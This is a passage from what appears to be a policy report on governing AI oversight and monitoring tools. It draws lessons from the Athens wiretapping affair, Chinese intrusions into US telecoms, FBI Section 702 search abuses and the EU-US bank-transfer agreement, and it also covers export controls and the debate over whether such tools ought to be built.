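Changing the question is the hardest of these to deal with, because the operator doesn't have to break into anything. Suppose a law lets an agency test whether chatbots help people build bombs, and a later government adds questions about how to organise a strike. The test questions are data, so the agency could replace them without changing the software. The enclave's hash, which would show the developer that the software had changed, would stay the same.

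The agency could prevent secret changes by publishing a commitment to the questions too. Every new version would have a different code, and journalists or opposition politicians could ask what had changed. The key-holders could refuse to run the new test, but if a valid law required it, refusing would be illegal. Only a court or a legislature could then stop the agency from using the tool to look for strikers.

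## Which legal and institutional limits keep a tool to its purpose?

Hardware can't determine which uses of a tool are acceptable, so laws and the institutions that enforce them must set the limits. AI oversight tools are too new for us to know which of these limits last. But governments have used telephone taps, intelligence databases and bank records for decades, and investigators have documented much of what went wrong.

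### What each limit does

| Limit | How it works | Misuse it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | A law names the permitted uses and bans the rest | Gradual extension to new uses |
| Warrant or independent approval | Someone outside the operator's team must agree before a search | Searches without a good reason |
| Short retention | The operator deletes data after a fixed time | Theft, and later demands for old records |
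| Tamper-evident log | Every query leaves a record that nobody can quietly alter | Secret searches by insiders |
| Separating collection from punishment | Whoever sees the data can't fine, prosecute or ban anyone | Coercion |
| Notice and appeal | The person or company affected learns of the search and can challenge it | Errors and retaliation |
| Expiry date | The power ends unless the legislature renews it | Powers that outlast the reason for them |
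| Liability | Whoever abuses the tool or fails to protect it faces penalties | Carelessness and deliberate abuse |

A limit on a tool's purpose is strongest when written into law, like the EU AI Act's confidentiality duty. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence had no such limit, so the company could give it a new purpose just by announcing one.

Independent approval requires a person to judge the reason for a search. Splitting a tool's key among several holders can force an official to ask for their approval, but it can't make them read the request carefully.

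In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If an insider deletes entry 500, the hash in entry 501 no longer matches the entry before it, which reveals the deletion. The operator could still hide a deletion by recomputing every later hash, so it should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside, such as a court.

Deleting data sooner leaves less of it to misuse. A chatbot company that stores a million conversations a day holds 30 million if it deletes them after 30 days, but about 1.8 billion if it keeps them for five years. The log of queries should last longer than the data, though, because an investigator may need it years later.

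### The phone taps in Athens

Modern telephone exchanges have a built-in function that lets police with legal authority listen to a suspect's calls. BadCyber's *The great Greek wiretapping affair* describes the usual safeguard, in which the phone company enters each order in a separate management system, and both that system and the exchange keep records. An auditor can then compare the active taps with the orders.

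Vodafone Greece had exchanges with the tapping function but had not yet bought the management system, so in theory nobody could start a tap. In August 2004, intruders installed software that used the function directly on three of the company's exchanges, and investigators later found it on a fourth. The software had 6,500 lines of code in a specialist language, according to The Register (2007).

*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how the intruders tapped the phones of the Greek prime minister, the mayor of Athens and at least 100 other prominent people. IEEE Spectrum, which published the article, lists activists and journalists among the targets.

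Vodafone discovered the taps by accident about seven months later, after it asked the exchanges' manufacturer, Ericsson, to look into undelivered text messages. It removed the software at once instead of watching to see who was using it. It also erased log data, and in July 2005 it destroyed the visitor books at one exchange. Greek regulators fined the company €76 million, but by then much of the evidence was gone. A company that faces liability for a breach should therefore have a duty to preserve the evidence.

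The court-order requirement did not stop the intruders, who never sought an order. A second set of records might have exposed them, but only if it was kept independently of the exchange, because their software was a *rootkit*, a program that hides its own presence. Spinellis notes that the security researcher Matt Blaze saw the case as evidence that built-in interception functions attract abuse. Another researcher, Steven Bellovin, agreed and stressed the need for logs and proper procedures, which Spinellis says were severely lacking.

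### Chinese intruders in American networks

Twenty years later, US phone companies had the same kind of problem. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in a joint statement that hackers linked to China had broken into several companies' networks. The hackers stole customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

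It is less clear how far the hackers got into the interception systems. TechTarget relays a Wall Street Journal report that they may have had access to the infrastructure that phone companies use to answer such requests. Officials thought the hackers wanted more than court-order data, according to SecurityWeek, and after months of investigation officials still didn't know the number of victims.

Even a list of wiretaps would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it could show which of its agents the FBI had found. An AI company's list of users it has reported to the police would be similarly sensitive.

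The FBI spotted the malicious activity and then told the companies, according to an earlier statement by the FBI and CISA. Removing intruders from such networks is hard. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners were still warning of Chinese state-sponsored efforts to keep long-term access to networks around the world.

### How the FBI searched foreign-intelligence data

The Section 702 cases concern misuse by authorised staff. This part of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the message may be collected too. FBI staff can search the collected data for an American's name or email address, but only if they have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence.

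FBI staff often had no such facts. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), from the Justice Department's inspector general, lists improper searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the attack on the US Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A court opinion unsealed in May 2023 revealed 278,000 improper uses of the database (McBrien, 2023). Some did less harm than that number suggests, since the court noted that one group of searches gave staff no access to raw communications (Anchorage Daily News, *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others*, 2023).

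The software made mistakes easy. Until 2021, it included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so some staff searched the data without knowing it. A batch tool also let staff search for thousands of names with a single justification.

The early fixes were weak. In 2019, the FBI began requiring a written reason for each search for an American, but users could choose one from a drop-down menu. A court questioned this, so the FBI made users write their own. Some then found ways to read the results without giving a reason, and since September 2023 the software has required one before running the search.

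A stronger limit existed only on paper. In 2018, Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crimes. By September 2023, the FBI had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases in which it should have, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). (PCLOB is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency.)

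### What changed after the FBI tightened its rules

In 2021, the FBI excluded Section 702 data from searches by default and began requiring its lawyers to approve large batches of searches. In 2023, it extended that requirement to batches of any size. A law passed in April 2024 required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit each one afterwards. The law also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

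| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms for Americans | 119,383 in 2022 | 7,413 in 2025 |
| Searches that failed the legal standard | About 9.4% of those reviewed in 2021 | 0.7% of searches for Americans in the year to April 2025 |
| Failed searches from batches | Tens of thousands, 2019 to 2021 | Two between September 2023 and the 2025 review |

Of 9,089 searches, 68 (0.7%) failed. Of those, 37 failed only because someone mistyped a search term, and 18 because staff didn't have enough facts to justify them.

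The batch figures are the best evidence that approval works, because the rule targeted one cause of errors. The other improvements are harder to attribute, since the FBI introduced many reforms within a few years. For example, searches for Americans fell by 93% between the first and second halves of 2021, when the default setting changed, but almost all the searches in the first half came from a few huge batches that one user ran to find possible victims of Russian hacking.

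The audits can also miss searches about Americans, because they automatically cover only those that FBI staff label that way. Government lawyers examined 10,667 searches with a different label and found 64 that should have been labeled as being about Americans.

From 2014, staff could use a filter to pick out one person's messages from their search results without giving a reason, and for a decade the system did not log the filter's use. Justice Department lawyers noticed it in August 2024 and later decided that each use was a new search. PCLOB's staff think the harm was probably small, because the filter almost always showed messages that the user had already found, but without logs nobody can count how often it was used.

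Approval still comes from inside the FBI. The Brennan Center, a legal institute, objects that the searches need no warrant. An amendment to require one failed on a 212–212 vote in the House of Representatives in April 2024.

The FBI's deputy director must approve searches about politicians and journalists. The 2024 law bars political appointees from approving them, but whether an appointee counts as political depends on the legal form of the appointment. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, yet he counted as a career appointee. The inspector general found no violation of the ban. The FBI keeps no record of the requests that a deputy director refuses, so outsiders can't tell how strict the approval is. Searches in the sensitive categories rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, which the FBI attributes mainly to operational need.

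Tighter rules can also deter proper searches. Justice Department officials told PCLOB that paperwork, frequent audits and fear of discipline may discourage staff from running searches they should run. Neither the department nor the FBI has studied this systematically, so it is unclear how much of the fall in searches protected privacy and how much led staff to miss real threats.

### European overseers for American searches

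After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained records of international bank transfers from SWIFT, a company based in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. American newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. The EU and the US then negotiated an agreement with much stricter rules, which took effect on 1 August 2010, according to European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). It works as follows:

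1. The Treasury requests data that it considers necessary for investigating terrorism. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that the request is justified and as narrow as possible.
2. SWIFT sends the data, which the Treasury must keep separate from its other databases.
3. An analyst who wants to search the data must show a reason to believe that the person is linked to terrorism. The agreement forbids *data mining*, meaning searches for suspicious patterns without a suspect.
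4. Independent overseers, including some appointed by the EU, review the searches. They can ask for more justification or block a search.
5. The Treasury deletes data that it has not extracted in a search within five years.

This arrangement combines purpose limitation, approval, logging and retention rules, and puts an outsider where the searches take place. According to the European Commission's joint review (2012), SWIFT also had its own full-time auditor of the programme.

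The European Commission later reported that searches fell from 1,115 a month to 828 between two review periods. The lower rate is about 10,000 a year, few enough for people to examine each one. Overseers could not have examined each of the FBI's three million searches in the first half of 2021.

The programme also seems useful. It produced more than 58,000 investigative leads between 2019 and 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*, though that figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented.

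It is harder to judge how well the overseers protect privacy. In 2022, the European Commission was satisfied overall after checking a random sample of searches, but it was reviewing an arrangement the EU itself had negotiated. The 2012 review teams did not check the system's log files.

The overseers have little control over how much data the Treasury collects. Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement* quotes Europol's data protection supervisors, who saw a tension between narrow requests and a programme that depends on "massive data sets - mostly of non-suspects". A later government that withdrew from the agreement might still hold up to five years of data.

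### Who noticed the failures?

| Case | What helped | What failed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens taps | Little, though the regulators later imposed a fine | Court orders, independent records | Engineers investigating lost text messages |
| US phone companies | FBI monitoring of threats | Protection of stored court-order data | The FBI |
| FBI searches | Lawyers' approval, outside audits, safer defaults | Drop-down reasons, the unused court-order rule | Justice Department reviewers |
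| Bank transfers | Overseers, purpose limitation | Secrecy until 2006, broad collection | Newspapers, before the agreement existed |

None of the people under surveillance in these cases raised the alarm. They couldn't appeal because they didn't know about the searches. The 2024 law requires the FBI, with some exceptions, to notify members of Congress when it searches for them, but ordinary Americans have no equivalent right. Notice is much more practical for AI companies facing an audit, since they usually know it is happening.

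Logs helped when someone outside the operating team read them. The inspector general concluded that the FBI's improper searches came to light because of oversight. Self-reporting is a weaker check. GAO (2026), which audits the government for Congress, examined a different FBI power and found that the bureau relied on staff to report their own violations, even though the bureau accepted that this probably missed many.

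Oversight bodies can weaken. The FBI's internal audit office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the bureau told staff that the office would no longer be separate. PCLOB's staff published their 2026 report without a vote because the board lacked a quorum. Safeguards can also expire, and they should last at least as long as the powers they limit. The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years, which forced Congress to look at it again, but the duty to audit every search for an American was also due to end by 20 April 2026.

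The FBI's experience applies most directly to the software that AI companies use to search conversations. That software should exclude private chats by default, require someone outside the search team to approve any batch of searches, and log the use of filters as well as searches. These measures would not stop hackers, so companies also need to store less data.

### Who may buy a monitoring tool?

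These limits apply to an operator under one country's law. If a company sells the tool abroad, the buyer's country may have no independent courts, auditors or newspapers.

The EU's main rule on exporting surveillance tools is Regulation 2021/821, which covers dual-use goods, meaning items with both civilian and military or security uses. The regulation lists some products, such as equipment for intercepting mobile phones, that need a licence for any export outside the EU. Under Article 5, unlisted *cyber-surveillance items* also need a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter who knows of such a use must inform the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

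Article 5 could apply to some AI monitoring software, but it covers only items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" using data from information or telecommunication systems. Under the Commission's 2024 guidance, covert surveillance must be the main purpose of the design, though it need not be the only possible use.

| Tool | Would Article 5 probably cover it? |
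|---|---|
| Software that secretly searches citizens' chatbot conversations for a police force | Yes, if the buyer may use it for repression |
| A company's abuse filter, adapted by the buyer to find dissidents | Unclear, because its designers had another purpose |
| Chip location checks | No, because they monitor machines, not people |
| A test of whether a model criticises the government | Probably not, because it monitors a model |

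The last of these could help a censor as much as the first helps the police. The regulation also doesn't limit surveillance inside the EU, and a government can still approve a dangerous sale. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Greece had licensed exports of Predator spyware to Madagascar.

The main objection to such controls is that they also block defenders. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, put software for breaking into computers on its list. Security researchers protested that they needed to send similar code across borders to report flaws and test repairs. In 2017, the group exempted disclosing flaws and responding to cyberattacks. Controls on AI tools could cause the same problem. An evaluator in Berlin might need a licence to send a colleague in Nairobi a set of prompts that bypass a chatbot's safeguards, while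 a government with skilled programmers could write its own monitoring software.

Any new control should therefore exempt research and incident response from the start. For other sales, the licence should depend on the buyer and on which version of the tool it gets. The seller of a tool like Anthropic's Clio could offer a foreign regulator a version that always runs with its privacy protections on, and refuse updates if the regulator misused it. A buyer could still modify software it had already received, so some buyers should not get the tool at all.

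### Build the tool or refuse?

Some people think it is safer not to build monitoring tools at all. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, and would concentrate power. Nvidia's David Reber objects more narrowly to backdoors and kill switches in chips.

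The record of the older tools supports them. The intruders in Athens exploited a function that Vodafone had never properly put into service. The FBI ignored a court-order rule for years. Oversight bodies lost staff, status and a quorum while the surveillance power they oversaw continued. A future government can repeal a purpose limitation in a week but would need much longer to build a monitoring system from nothing.

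Others think that refusing to build monitoring tools would leave people without protection. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if a technology appeared that could let small groups kill huge numbers of people, preventing disaster might require far more effective policing and surveillance. He accepts that these measures could help a despot. Yonadav Shavit, a co-author of the training-transcript method for checking data, has proposed a narrower system. It would monitor only large-scale training on specialised chips and try to keep the models and data confidential.

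Refusal can also lead to cruder methods, such as the blanket inspections that *The Closing Window* expects between states without trusted monitoring. The older cases offer some support for this. Before the bank-transfer agreement, the Treasury obtained European data without European overseers. PCLOB relays anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff, discouraged from running searches, may be reading through Section 702 data by hand, which could expose more innocent people's messages than a well-aimed search would.

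Opponents and supporters of building such a tool disagree partly about whether governments are more likely to keep refusing to build it or to preserve its safeguards through elections, budget cuts and emergencies. Refusal would have to last even after an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people, when a frightened legislature might approve a hastily built tool with few limits.

One way to decide whether to build a tool is to consider what it could do if all its safeguards failed. A system that reveals only which country a chip is in would give a hostile government little power over individuals, so it is reasonable to build it even though its safeguards may erode. Software that can search everyone's private conversations for any topic could help such a government find most of its opponents. Purpose limitation and approval rules are too fragile to justify building that software for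 a state, even if it would catch some dangerous people.

Building such a tool but leaving it switched off until an emergency would be a poor compromise. Overseers would get no practice in supervising it, and someone else may switch it on first, as happened with Vodafone's unused tapping function.
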